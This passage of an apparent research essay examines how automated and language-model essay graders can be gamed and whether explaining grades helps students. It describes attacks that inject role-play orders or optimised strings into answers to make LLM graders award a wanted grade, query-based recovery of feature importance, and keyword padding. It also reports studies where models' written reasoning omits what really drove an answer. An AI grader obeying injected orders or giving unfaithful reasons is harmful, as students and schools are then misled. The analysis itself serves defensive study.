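Amich and Eshete attribute the complete success against most of the first group to those detectors' yes-or-no features, since the attack only had to flip each helpful feature once. They altered the lists of features that described the programs but did not check that a working program could have those features. Making such a program may be hard, and a student faces the same difficulty, because they have to write an actual sentence with the chosen features.

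The 13.4 points also don't isolate how much the explanations added to the attack, because they are not adjusted for the extra queries that LIME and SHAP make. The attackers could calculate their own explanations, so the detectors didn't have to supply any.

### Explanations that attackers make themselves

Milli and colleagues show how to estimate a gradient from a model's scores. For each feature *j*, the attacker changes the input by a small amount *t* in that feature alone and calculates

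(*f*(*x* with *t* added to *xⱼ*) − *f*(*x*)) / *t*.

The 51-query method described above works on the fifty-feature grader, so a school that allows each student 60 submissions gains little by withholding the explanation.

If a school hides importance scores but shows the grader's confidence to two decimal places, a student can still estimate the importance of each word in an answer by deleting the words one at a time and seeing how the confidence changes. If the school shows only pass-or-fail verdicts, this method usually fails unless the student first finds an answer close to the pass mark.

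Attackers can also get explanations from a substitute model. Oksuz and colleagues review another study by Yan and colleagues, in which explanations that the attackers derived themselves gave part of the advantage of official ones. Students who practise on a public language model can likewise ask it for reasons as well as marks. The reasons may not apply to the school's grader, but students can test them.

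Withholding explanations therefore works best for a grader that the school trained itself, that returns only verdicts and that accepts few submissions. But students who use such a grader have the fewest other ways to find out why they got their grade.

### What the attacks on graders measured

*GradingAttack* offers a partial comparison. Its plain role-play orders succeeded more often than its strings optimised with gradients in 28 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five datasets, even though a program had up to 500 rounds to improve each 20-token string.

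This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the gradients, because the two attacks used different kinds of text. Treating it as a measurement of marginal leakage would give a negative result, as if knowing the gradients made an attack worse. The relevant measure is how much the best available attack improves. That can't be less than zero, because an attacker who has the gradients can ignore them and write a plain order.

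By that standard, the gradients usually added nothing, but they helped in one case. On SciEntsBank, Llama 3.1 gave the desired grade 5% of the time in response to the order and 15% in response to the optimised string. The string also did better in six other combinations, but by less than 2.5 points. Gradients may be most useful against a model that resists plain orders. This is only one result, although it comes from the only one of the five datasets with answers from real students. For the other four, 42 language models wrote the answers.

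Li and colleagues' success rates may overstate the effect of an attack, because they count every response that contains the grade the attacker wanted, which may include wrong answers the grader would have accepted anyway. They also report the increase in the share of wrong answers accepted as correct, which is lower. On Chinese primary-school mathematics problems, the optimised strings had a success rate above 35% but raised acceptance of wrong answers by just over 15 percentage points.

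Their second measure, the camouflage attack score, combines success with how well an attack hides. They reason that a teacher might notice if the grader's overall accuracy suddenly changed. If *S* is the success rate and *a* is the accuracy after the attack divided by the accuracy before it, with a maximum of 0.99, the score is

√*S* × 1 / (π√(*a*(1 − *a*))).

The optimised strings scored higher than the orders on every dataset. However, the formula's second factor is about 3.2 both when *a* is 0.99, as intended, and when *a* is 0.01, so an attack that destroyed nearly all of the grader's accuracy would count as perfectly hidden. Attacks also scored better when they turned right answers into wrong ones as well as the reverse, which keeps the average steady but doesn't help a student.

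The study that comes closest to testing an explanation of a grader is *Stumping E-Rater*, which Powers and colleagues first published in 2001. ETS invited people to write essays that would trick its essay grader, e-rater. According to a summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), ETS had described to these writers e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the particular cue words it looked for. This explained the whole grader, which is far more than a student normally gets with a grade.

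The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS specialists in writing assessment. They predicted that e-rater would score 30 of their essays too high, and it did for 26 (87%). In eight cases, the score was at least two points higher than the human raters' average, on a 1-to-6 scale. Predictions that e-rater would score an essay too low were right for only 10 of 24 essays (42%).

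ETS did not report results for writers who tried to fool e-rater without the description, so the second half of the formula is missing and nobody knows how many of the 26 successes depended on the description. Some may have required no knowledge at all. Another study that Wendler and Bridgeman summarise found that e-rater at that time gave very high and very low scores less often than people did, so a deliberately terrible essay had a fair chance of getting a higher score from e-rater than from a person. A student might also well try the most successful trick, repeating the same paragraphs, without any help.

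### An experiment on graders

No published study appears to have measured how much a grader's explanations add to an attack. None of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues review included an attack on a grader, and the recent experiments on language-model graders gave attackers scores but not written reasons.

Researchers could fill this gap with an experiment using existing methods. They would randomly divide students into groups that practise on the same grader, with the same questions, time and number of submissions. One group would see only verdicts. Each of the other groups would also see one type of explanation: a rubric line, a written reason, word-importance scores or a counterfactual. The researchers would offer every group the same reward for finding wrong answers that the grader accepts. Afterwards, all the students would answer new questions without feedback. Both the grader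 and human markers who didn't know which group each student was in would mark these answers.

The human marks are needed because explanations may also teach students the subject. Learning raises both the deserved mark *r*(*x*) and the grader's mark *g*(*x*), while gaming raises only *g*(*x*). The marginal leakage of an explanation would be the average of *g*(*x*) − *r*(*x*) in its group minus the same average in the verdict-only group. The change in *r*(*x*) would measure how much the explanation helped students learn, so a school could compare the benefit with the risk.

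The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the grader accepts 13.4% of wrong answers from the verdict-only group, as it did in the Darmstadt class, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. They would need about 500 wrong answers from each group, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages at the 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because answers by the same student tend to be similar. The 24 Darmstadt students wrote 328 wrong answers in a week, so five groups would probably require several hundred students.

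In a smaller laboratory version, researchers could train a grader to have a known flaw, such as rewarding a particular adverb, and count how many queries attackers need to discover it with each type of explanation. They could use language models as attackers, which would make it easy to repeat the test with budgets of 10, 60 and 1,800 queries. Another group of attackers should see only verdicts but be allowed to run LIME themselves, with every query counted, to show how much protection withholding explanations provides. The researchers should report the best attack in each group as well as the average, since one student who finds a reliable trick can share it with the whole class.

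## Whether explanations help students understand their grades

Schools accept the risks of explaining grades because they expect students to benefit. An explanation could help a student understand a grade, trust it as much as it deserves, do better work later or notice a mistake worth appealing. It can provide one of these benefits without the others. Feedback about plant roots can teach a child biology even if it has nothing to do with how the grader determined the grade, and a student can understand and trust a grade that is wrong.

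### Trust and understanding

In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested whether explanations changed students' motivation and their trust in an essay grader. They first asked students what information they needed, then designed two explanations. One described how the system graded essays in general, and the other stated its accuracy. Compared with no explanation, neither affected trust or motivation. The grade had a large influence, especially how far it differed from the grade students thought they deserved. If students judge a grader mainly by whether it agrees with them, their trust is a poor measure of how well it grades.

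Neither explanation dealt with the student's own essay, so the experiment doesn't show whether local explanations would have worked better. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026), a newer randomised trial, leaves the same question open. Students in an American computing course described in plain English what short pieces of code did, and a GPT-4 grader returned a verdict and written feedback. The researchers told 81 students how they had developed the grader, quizzed them on it, and showed them its accuracy on each exercise. They told the other 74 only that an AI grader would mark their work.

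On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average, and the others rated it at 0.59. The difference is modest, about 0.36 standard deviations, and the informed students may have been repeating the accuracy figures they had just seen. It was the only statistically significant difference among nine survey questions (p = 0.027), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing nine questions. The informed students were no more willing to have the grader mark their exams (0.78 against 0.84), and they did no better on a short test afterwards.

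By contrast, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that explaining how SHAP works increased learners' trust in a language-model essay grader. But more trust is a benefit only when the grade is right. To test whether an explanation produces appropriate trust, researchers would need to give students both correct and incorrect grades and see whether the explanation helps students tell them apart. Orgill and colleagues asked about the grader's overall accuracy, which cannot show this.

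There is better evidence that students misunderstand graders when nobody explains them. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021), Hsu, Li and colleagues studied a grader with about 90% accuracy that counted towards homework and exam marks. Students' mistaken theories of how it worked could lead them to write worse answers. Orgill and colleagues recount that some students believed it only looked for keywords. That theory was wrong for this grader but largely right for the one in Darmstadt, so students cannot safely assume that it applies in every course.

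Orgill and colleagues tried to correct such beliefs by telling students that their grader judged the overall meaning of an answer. They also advised students to reword a rejected answer, since the grader was occasionally wrong. This advice is sensible for honest students and reveals no particular flaw, but an attacker would also look for flaws by rewording and resubmitting answers.

Written reasons can create new misunderstandings when students compare them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined language-model feedback on a multiple-choice question in a statistics exam. Students with the same score received feedback that differed notably in length and content. Some got comments only on the answer options, while others also got an explanation of the statistical concepts. Students who compared their feedback might reasonably conclude that the grader had found different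 faults in their work.

### Better work afterwards

The evidence is more encouraging for feedback on how to improve. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) reports that several studies have found students do as well with a language model's feedback as with a person's, or better, though some findings are negative.

*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) describes another study, a randomised trial in which feedback from ChatGPT improved trainee teachers' writing more than feedback from human experts. Trainees with ChatGPT's feedback also spent longer on it and wrote longer texts. The paper calls the experts' feedback static, which suggests that everyone got the same comments, so ChatGPT's advantage may have come from responding to each text. The paper's own study, of people training as tutors, found that the benefit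 depended on learners choosing to use the feedback.

Feedback can be useful even if the model writes none of it. Orgill and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a GPT model identified the part of the rubric that a student's mathematical proof was missing, and the system returned a comment that people had written in advance for that gap. Students who used the grader wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without access to it, although only about half said they were satisfied with it and that it had helped. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the comments from that of getting an immediate grade. Still, this design suits a school worried about leaks, because the comments show students only which part of the rubric the grader marked as missing.

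More detailed feedback does not reliably help students. *It's Complicated* (2026) compared single-issue feedback with broader diagnoses, both generated by a language model, in a programming course. In the first period of the course, students resubmitted faster after single-issue feedback than after none, but more slowly after a diagnosis. In the second period, they resubmitted more slowly after either kind than after none. Neither kind was clearly associated with whether students eventually solved the exercise.

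A school could easily miss this if it used another language model to judge its explanations. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that models tend to overrate feedback that covers everything needed to reach the right answer. Learners often scored the same feedback lower, including on how clearly it presented the key points.

### Noticing a wrong grade

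Students are poor at noticing mistakes in their favour, even when given a good explanation. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) had computing students do a series of code-reading exercises and then a slightly altered series. After each answer, the students saw the grader's verdict, model answers and a labelled diagram of the code. The researchers could not randomly assign grading errors without forcing some students to write wrong answers, so they compared what students learned after correct and incorrect verdicts, adjusting for differences such as students' confidence and course grades.

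Students learned less when the grader accepted a wrong answer. Many skimmed or skipped the feedback, and being marked right seemed to make students reluctant to admit they were wrong. Stronger students noticed these grading errors less often than weaker students did, and their later results suffered more. Any student could have found the mistake by reading the model answer, which did not depend on the grader's verdict.

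When the grader rejected a right answer, students who took part through a survey learned less, but students who were interviewed did not. The researchers suspect that having to explain their thinking kept the interviewed students from learning less. A school could apply this by asking students which rubric line they think they met before showing them the reason for the grade.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Azad and colleagues in which students often appealed when a grader had correctly marked their answer wrong. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher reports that students challenge the tool much sooner than they would challenge the teacher. A few students won points back, almost always because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page or the writing was too faint. To spot such an error, a student needs to know which part of the work the grader missed, but not how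 the model works.

Many grades may be worth questioning. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading AI systems gave more than 750 undergraduate essays the same degree class as human markers only about half the time. But these disagreements don't show whether the AI or the human marker was wrong. In *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error* (Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues, 2024), people and a trained automated grader re-marked old exam answers without seeing the official marks. The automated grader's median error, measured against those marks, was 44% smaller than the people's.

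### Whether a written reason is true

When a school simply asks a language model why it gave a mark, Morley and Walland see no grounds for assuming that the stated reason had anything to do with the grade. Models are trained to produce coherent text, which need not be true, so the explanation is likely to be believable but inaccurate. A student who appeals against the written reason is relying on that assumption.

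Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can omit things that affected the answer, although it might seem more trustworthy because it comes before the grade. Morley and Walland describe how researchers at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 by giving it questions with and without a clue. When the clue changed the model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the clue only 30% of the time on average on one set of questions. In grading, an essay's length could similarly affect the mark without appearing in the reasoning.

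Comparing a model's reasons with a person's does not solve this problem. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave reasons for essay scores that closely matched human raters' reasons in meaning. This shows that the models' reasons were plausible, but they may not be what determined the scores. A model could cite weak evidence even if a short second paragraph had lowered the score.

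A better test is to remove the text a model identifies as important and see whether the score changes. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, language models scored the quality of teachers' feedback in lesson transcripts from 1 to 7 and listed the ten sentences that had most affected the score. The researchers deleted those sentences one at a time and had the same model rescore the transcript after each deletion. With all ten gone, Qwen3 235B's score had fallen by about 0.39 points on average, whereas deleting random sentences of similar length raised it by about 0.04. Mistral Small's score fell by about 0.03 when its listed sentences were deleted and by about 0.02 when random ones were, so its list was hardly better than chance.

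Some sentences lower a score and others raise it, so these averages may hide larger effects that cancel out. The researchers conclude that SHAP identifies influential sentences more reliably, although the largest fall they measured for SHAP, about 0.33 points with a BERT grader, was smaller than Qwen's. Even the best grader had the same average error as giving every transcript the median score. The results suggest that a model's stated reasons can be partly true, and that how true they are depends heavily on the model.

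Essay feedback usually goes criterion by criterion, for example "two marks lost for vocabulary". In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined the internal activity of 25 small open models to see whether the criteria work separately. They started with good English essays by Taiwanese college students and had another model damage each one in a single respect, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. For each criterion, they compared a model's activity on the good and damaged versions to find a direction, a pattern of numbers that they could add to the activity while the model scored an essay.

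When an essay's grammar was damaged, adding the grammar direction raised its score hardly more than adding the vocabulary direction did. Across criteria, the matching direction had an average advantage of 0.0074 points on scales that go up to 5 or 6, about 2% of its effect. The advantage should have been larger if the criteria worked separately. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect on scores in general. A comment about vocabulary might therefore describe a real weakness in an essay and still be wrong about what lowered the score.

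Huang and colleagues used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and most of the models agreed only modestly with human raters. The seven that agreed best showed the same pattern, but the largest commercial models may work differently. The researchers also point out that the models may be imitating people. Human raters are prone to a halo effect, in which their overall impression of an essay influences their marks for every criterion.

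### Whether human markers' reasons deserve more trust

Morley and Walland argue that, in a system that works well, people can trust a human examiner's explanation to a degree that doesn't seem possible with current language models. An examiner can write notes on a script to show where it meets the criteria, and can explain a disputed mark to a team leader. Exam boards train examiners, check their marking against that of others and hold them accountable. Many examiners also teach, which may give them more empathy with students and a stronger wish to get the result right.

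Morley and Walland also deny that human judgement is as much of a black box as a language model. They accept Bonezzi and colleagues' argument that people project their own way of thinking onto others, and so believe they understand human decisions better than they do. But people can still reason about one another's beliefs and intentions, and social scientists can study how examiners behave without knowing how the brain works. Language models reach decisions very differently, even when they write like people.

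This reply is convincing about accountability but less so about truth, because an honest examiner can be mistaken about what influenced a mark. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, cite psychological research from the 1970s which found that people often cannot accurately report what drove their decisions. They suggest that human markers typically form an overall judgement of an essay and then put together reasons for it.

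Their own experiment adds little to this. They analysed 400 assessments by ten tutors who had marked school essays on ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence, and calculated how well the evidence supported each total mark. Removing the marks for the criteria changed the result substantially, while removing highlighted passages hardly changed it, so they suggest that tutors may choose the passages afterwards to justify a mark. But the formula would give this result however the tutors had decided, because it gives every passage the mark for its whole criterion and then takes the average. If a tutor gives 2 marks out of 6 for characters and highlights four passages, each passage counts as one third, so the average is still one third after one passage is removed.

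Morley and Walland also compare human marking in a well-run exam system with the language models of mid-2025, and some of the safeguards they describe could apply to a machine. An exam board can insert scripts with agreed marks to check an automated grader, just as it checks examiners. But it can't yet ask the grader about a strange mark and rely on the answer. A human examiner may misremember why a script got 12 marks, but can look at it again and either defend the 12 using the rubric or admit that it should have been 15.

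### What an untrue reason is worth in an appeal

An untrue reason contains very little information about the grader. That makes it attractive to a school that worries about cheating, since praising the child's understanding of roots would not reveal the adverb trick. But it also means the reason can't show a student with an unfairly low grade what went wrong.

The grader rejected the student's fair answer, "Because the seed needs liquid", probably because two expected words were missing. A language model asked to justify the verdict might write that the answer doesn't explain the root's role clearly enough, and the student would then spend the appeal arguing about clarity. If the model wrote that the answer doesn't mention anything the plant takes up, the student could point to the word "liquid" and win the appeal. Neither reason is faithful, but the student can check the second one against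 the answer.

So an unfaithful reason can still support an appeal if it includes a rubric line and the exact words in the answer that fail to meet it. An attacker learns little from such a reason beyond the rubric. But like any justification of a single grade, it won't reveal faults that show up only across many answers.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) proposes giving instructors and students different explanations. Instructors would see detailed reasons, evidence for each rubric line, the grader's confidence and possible alternative scores. Students would get a shorter, constructive version without the grading deliberations. This limits leaks, but a student could decide against appealing without knowing that the grader had nearly given a higher mark. Referring low-confidence grades to a person, as Filighera and colleagues recommend, would catch some of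 these cases without an appeal.

But a person who reviews a grade may be too ready to accept the machine's mark. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. They randomly labelled the score as coming from an AI or a person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

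The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when a score was too harsh, teachers' corrections left a 22% larger gap in fairness if the score was labelled as AI-generated. The label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient. Teachers were therefore most likely to let the AI's mistakes stand when the score was too harsh, and those are the scores that students appeal. A fluent written reason might make teachers defer even more, though the experiment did not test this. The safest procedure is to give the second marker only the answer and the rubric, and to reveal the AI's grade and its reason after the marker has settled on a new mark.

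## Whether students who know the scoring rules study or game

A student who finds out why an answer lost marks will probably write the next one differently. If the grader rewards both knowledge and length, the student can raise the mark by learning more or by writing more. Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification, where people change what they submit to do well under the rule used to judge them.

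Much of this research builds on a model that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, in which such changes never improve anyone. A loan applicant might take out several credit cards to look reliable, but doing so makes them no more likely to repay the loan. Other models also let people get better at what the rule is supposed to measure. They suit education better, since one purpose of an exam is to make students study.

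### An hour of study or an hour of padding

Suppose a grader measures the content and length of an essay and adds them up with weights *a* and *b*:

score = *a* × content + *b* × length.

An hour of study adds 1 unit of content, while an hour spent memorising stock sentences that can pad any answer adds 3 units of length. Study therefore raises the mark by *a* per hour, and padding raises it by 3*b*. A student who knows the weights and cares only about the mark will pad if *b* is more than a third of *a*, and study if it is less.

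| Content weight | Length weight | Gain from ten hours of study | Gain from ten hours of padding | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 marks | 12 marks | pads |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 marks | 6 marks | studies |

The board could ignore length altogether, but it would lose some accuracy, because students who know more tend to write more. Suppose the content measure typically misses a student's true level by 2 marks, an estimate from length misses it by 2.45, and the two errors are independent. (These are standard deviations.) With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the typical error of the combined score is

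√(0.6² × 2² + 0.4² × 2.45²) ≈ 1.55 marks,

which is the lowest that any weights can achieve. With 0.8 and 0.2 it is 1.67, and with content alone it is 2. Lowering the length weight far enough to make study pay thus raises the error by about 8%, while dropping length raises it by 29%.

These figures hold only if nobody pads. Under the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a student who spends ten hours padding scores 12 marks more than an equally knowledgeable student who doesn't pad, nearly eight times the typical error. The grader that looks best on old answers may therefore be the worse choice once students know how it works.

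The example also assumes that study doesn't make answers longer. If an hour of study added a unit of length as well as a unit of content, it would earn *a* + *b*, and students would study if *b* was less than half of *a*. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, study would earn 1 mark an hour and padding 0.9.

### When a grading rule can induce study

Studying can raise several measurements at once, an advantage central to Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their example, a teacher grades a course on a test and homework. An hour of study adds 2 units to both scores. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 units to the test score only, and an hour of looking up homework answers adds 3 to the homework score only.

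An hour of cheating on the test or the homework raises that score more than an hour of study does. But if the two count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. As long as scores rise in proportion to effort, study raises the grade most whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of it.

Now suppose an hour of study adds only 1 unit to each score. A student can get the same result by spending 20 minutes cheating on the test and 20 minutes looking up homework answers, 40 minutes in total. No choice of weights will then make study worthwhile.

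Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the general obstacle. Provided that better scores never lead to a worse grade, no rule, however complicated, can induce study if some mixture of other activities achieves at least the same scores in less time. If there is no such mixture, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough.

The proof assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each score, and that students know the rule and respond to it perfectly. It also assumes that cheating carries no risk of punishment and no guilt, so real students may study even where the model predicts that they won't. Much test preparation falls between study and cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, of which supporters of high-stakes testing want only three: working more effectively, teaching more and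 working harder.

The result is useful for a board that hopes to fix its problems by adjusting weights. Suppose the essay grader measures content by keywords, and an hour of memorising them adds 2 units of measured content. Even if an hour of study adds one unit each of content and length, a student can get the same gains in 50 minutes by memorising keywords for 30 minutes and practising padding for 20. This is faster than studying whatever the weights, so the board has to measure something that study improves and these tricks don't.

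### Students who have to guess the rule

When the scoring rule is hidden, students still respond to what they believe it is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can lead to mistakes that an open rule would avoid.

Suppose students deserve to pass if their work is worth at least 50 marks, and any of them can add up to 10 marks by padding. An exam board that expects this sets the pass mark at 60. If students know the pass mark, everyone who deserves to pass pads enough to do so, and nobody else can reach 60. The padding wastes time, but the right students pass. If the board keeps the pass mark secret, a student whose work is worth 55 may think 50 is enough, decide not to pad, and fail.

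Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of opacity, which is the error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. Suppose the open rule misjudges 5% of people and hiding it changes the result for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections of the open rule's mistakes, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. Secrecy always reduces accuracy when it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the open rule misjudges.

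In this model, everyone whose result changes would have passed under the open rule and fails under the hidden one.

The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website. Simulated applicants tried to learn the rule from the details and results of a sample of other people. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 when they contained 4,096 people. One simulated applicant would have got a loan without changing anything, but knew mostly people who had been refused, made the wrong changes and was refused too.

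The loss can also be negative, as it was in some of the other experiments, because people who misunderstand a rule may fail to exploit it. The result also depends on the lender preparing for well-informed applicants and then keeping them uninformed. A lender that knew what applicants believed could adjust its rule accordingly. The lesson for exams is fairly narrow. A board that marks more strictly because it expects gaming should tell students so, or honest students will lose marks.

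Newer work looks at students who know part of the rule or learn it over time. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones, much as students might learn from last year's results. Hiding the rule can multiply the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how the average weights past rules. If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times as high. This is a worst case, and the average case may be much better.

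*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule. In its model, people put in enough effort to be fairly sure of passing, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's students always try to score higher. The first assumption seems more realistic for a licence exam than for a competitive one.

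*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) considers a policy between secrecy and openness, in which the decision-maker publishes a range of possible rules. In the first version of the essay example, a board might announce that length has a weight between 0.1 and 0.3, with the remaining weight on content. A student who considers every weight in the range equally likely expects 0.8 marks from an hour of study and 0.6 from an hour of padding, and so studies. The board can then use a length weight of 0.3, with a typical error of 1.58 marks, although a student who knew the exact weight would pad. This works only until students learn that the board always uses the top of the range.

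### When the decision-maker gains from openness

Revealing how an algorithm works can benefit even a decision-maker who expects people to fake whatever they can. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models an employer whose algorithm uses two kinds of feature. Causal features, such as relevant training, make someone better at the job. Correlational features have tended to accompany ability, but acquiring them doesn't improve it.

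If the employer publishes the algorithm, applicants of all abilities may acquire the correlational feature, which then no longer distinguishes between them. Able applicants then need another way to stand out, and they can improve the causal feature more easily than others can. The employer gets better-trained staff and, in some cases, more accurate predictions. This can happen even if most of the secret algorithm's accuracy came from correlational features that take almost no effort to fake.

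Applicants are often worse off, because they have to do more work to get the same jobs. The study leaves aside other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four researchers worked.

In grading, knowledge is the causal feature and length a correlational one. If every student padded, the board would have to retrain its grader to ignore length, and good students could stand out only by knowing more. An exam board should value this extra learning more than an employer does, because learning is the purpose of the course. But until the board retrains the grader, the students who pad best get the best marks, and students who sit the exam that year gain nothing from a fairer one later. The argument also fails if students can fake content as easily as length, because they then have no honest way to stand out.

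### Keywords on Edgenuity

In 2020 American schoolchildren gamed the grader on Edgenuity, an online learning platform that more than 20,000 schools were then using, though nobody had explained the grader's rule to them. Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer history homework. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, and his mother, Dana Simmons, realised that a computer must have given it.

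Lazare's mother worked out by trial and error how to score well with the grader. The Independent quotes her recipe, which was two full sentences followed by a "word salad of all possibly applicable keywords". For a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, Lazare added words such as "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India". Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded By AI* reproduces a passage by Monica Chin of The Verge, who reported that he usually took such words from the article or video the question was about. From then on he got full marks. His mother said he had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing".

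Other students copied the question into the answer box and got a perfect score, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. Another told The Verge that listing keywords worked "more often than not" when they had no idea of the answer.

The rule was not secret. A reader's comment under Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) quotes a description from the company's website: for some questions, an answer with no keywords got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%, while for others the mark depended on how many keywords the answer contained. Filighera and colleagues also link to a help page where Edgenuity compares its automatic grading methods. The students might have found the rule online, but they didn't need to look it up.

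The case rests on a family's account and a few students' comments, and nobody measured what Lazare learned. He may have learned something while looking for keywords. Short answers were also only a small part of the work on the platform. Still, the case shows that secrecy does little to protect a very simple rule. Explaining this rule would have saved other families some trial and error, but only a different way of measuring content could have rewarded students for studying, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

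The gaming also began with a disappointing grade that nobody had explained. Feedback naming the missing idea might have sent Lazare back to the article for a different reason. It might not have stopped him from gaming the grader for long, since he told The Verge that doing so seemed "an easy way to get a good grade".

### Gaming as a legal argument for secrecy

Legal scholars disagree about how much weight such cases deserve when an organisation wants to keep an algorithm secret. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is trying to estimate. Strapping a fitness tracker to a dog to impress a health insurer is gaming by this definition, but taking up exercise for the same purpose isn't. They also count short courses for the SAT, an American college admission test, as gaming, because they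 think these courses do little to prepare students for college.

Bambauer and Zarsky consider gaming extremely common and expect it to make decisions less accurate in many cases. It also favours people with the time and money to learn the rules. An organisation can respond by revealing less, collecting more data, making its model more complicated, changing it often, or relying on characteristics that people can't easily alter. Bambauer and Zarsky don't say that secrecy is the best response. They also see some value in gaming, since it gives people a little control over how others judge them.

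Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think organisations cite the threat of gaming far too readily. They argue that people can game an algorithm only if it relies on measurements loosely connected to what it should assess, and if they can change those measurements and understand how the algorithm combines them well enough to make the right changes. Even then, people will try only if the reward is worth the effort. For example, a mortgage applicant who learns that income and savings matter can do little about either before the bank decides.

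Written answers meet these conditions better than most of the examples in the article. Length and keywords are loosely connected to knowledge. A student also writes every word the grader reads, whereas credit scores draw on records that lenders supply. Padding takes a few minutes in the exam and some practice beforehand, and it may win the student a university place.

Students can game an automated grader with less understanding of the algorithm than Cofone and Strandburg suggest. The two expect complexity to protect machine-learning models, because a person might have to change many features together. But adding a single adverb could fool the Darmstadt graders, and the students there only had to notice what worked.

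So a board that fears gaming has a better case than a bank does. But Cofone and Strandburg also point out that not all strategic behaviour does harm, a point that fits education very well. A student who learns that an answer must explain how roots take up water, and then studies roots, deserves the higher mark. Someone may even fool an algorithm into giving them the result they deserved. If a grader rejects "Because the seed needs liquid" because it lacks the word "plant", a student who adds the word is correcting the grader's mistake.

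They recommend publishing more while holding back the details that people could exploit. For instance, an organisation could list the features its algorithm uses but not their weights. Some features are so obviously relevant that naming them tells people nothing new. Students already know, for example, that content counts.

This compromise can backfire for graders. Suppose the board in the first essay example has lowered the length weight to 0.2 and announces only that content and length both count. A student who thinks the length weight is as likely to be 0.4 as 0.2 expects 0.9 marks from an hour of padding and 0.7 from an hour of study, and so pads. If the board had published the weights, the student would have studied. Withholding the weights helps only if they reward padding more than study, and weights like that are a worse problem than disclosure.

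A board's warnings about gaming may not be sincere. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat decision-making organisations like the board as agents of the public, with interests that may differ from the public's. An organisation that says it needs secrecy to prevent gaming may really be hiding a cheap or biased system. It also chooses how easy its system is to game, and secrecy may cost it less than building a better one.

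One proposal is to use the pattern of errors to decide when an organisation should have to reveal more about its grader. An exam board, for example, would publish how often its grader marks too high or too low, overall and for different groups of students, which would not help anyone game it. If the errors fell mostly on one group or in one direction, the board would have to explain why or disclose more about the grader. It could disclose different things to different people, since an independent reviewer might need the weights while a student needs the reasons for a grade.

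A grader that gives too many high marks would be a good test of the proposal. Students rarely appeal against marks that are too high, so the board saves money and has little reason to find out why the grader gives them, unless it has to publish figures from random re-marking.

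## Whether graders can be made hard enough to fool

An exam board could safely publish its whole grader if marks rose only when answers got better. Developers have tried to get closer to this by training graders to resist known tricks, building detectors for gamed answers, and sending doubtful answers to human markers.

### Training on gamed answers

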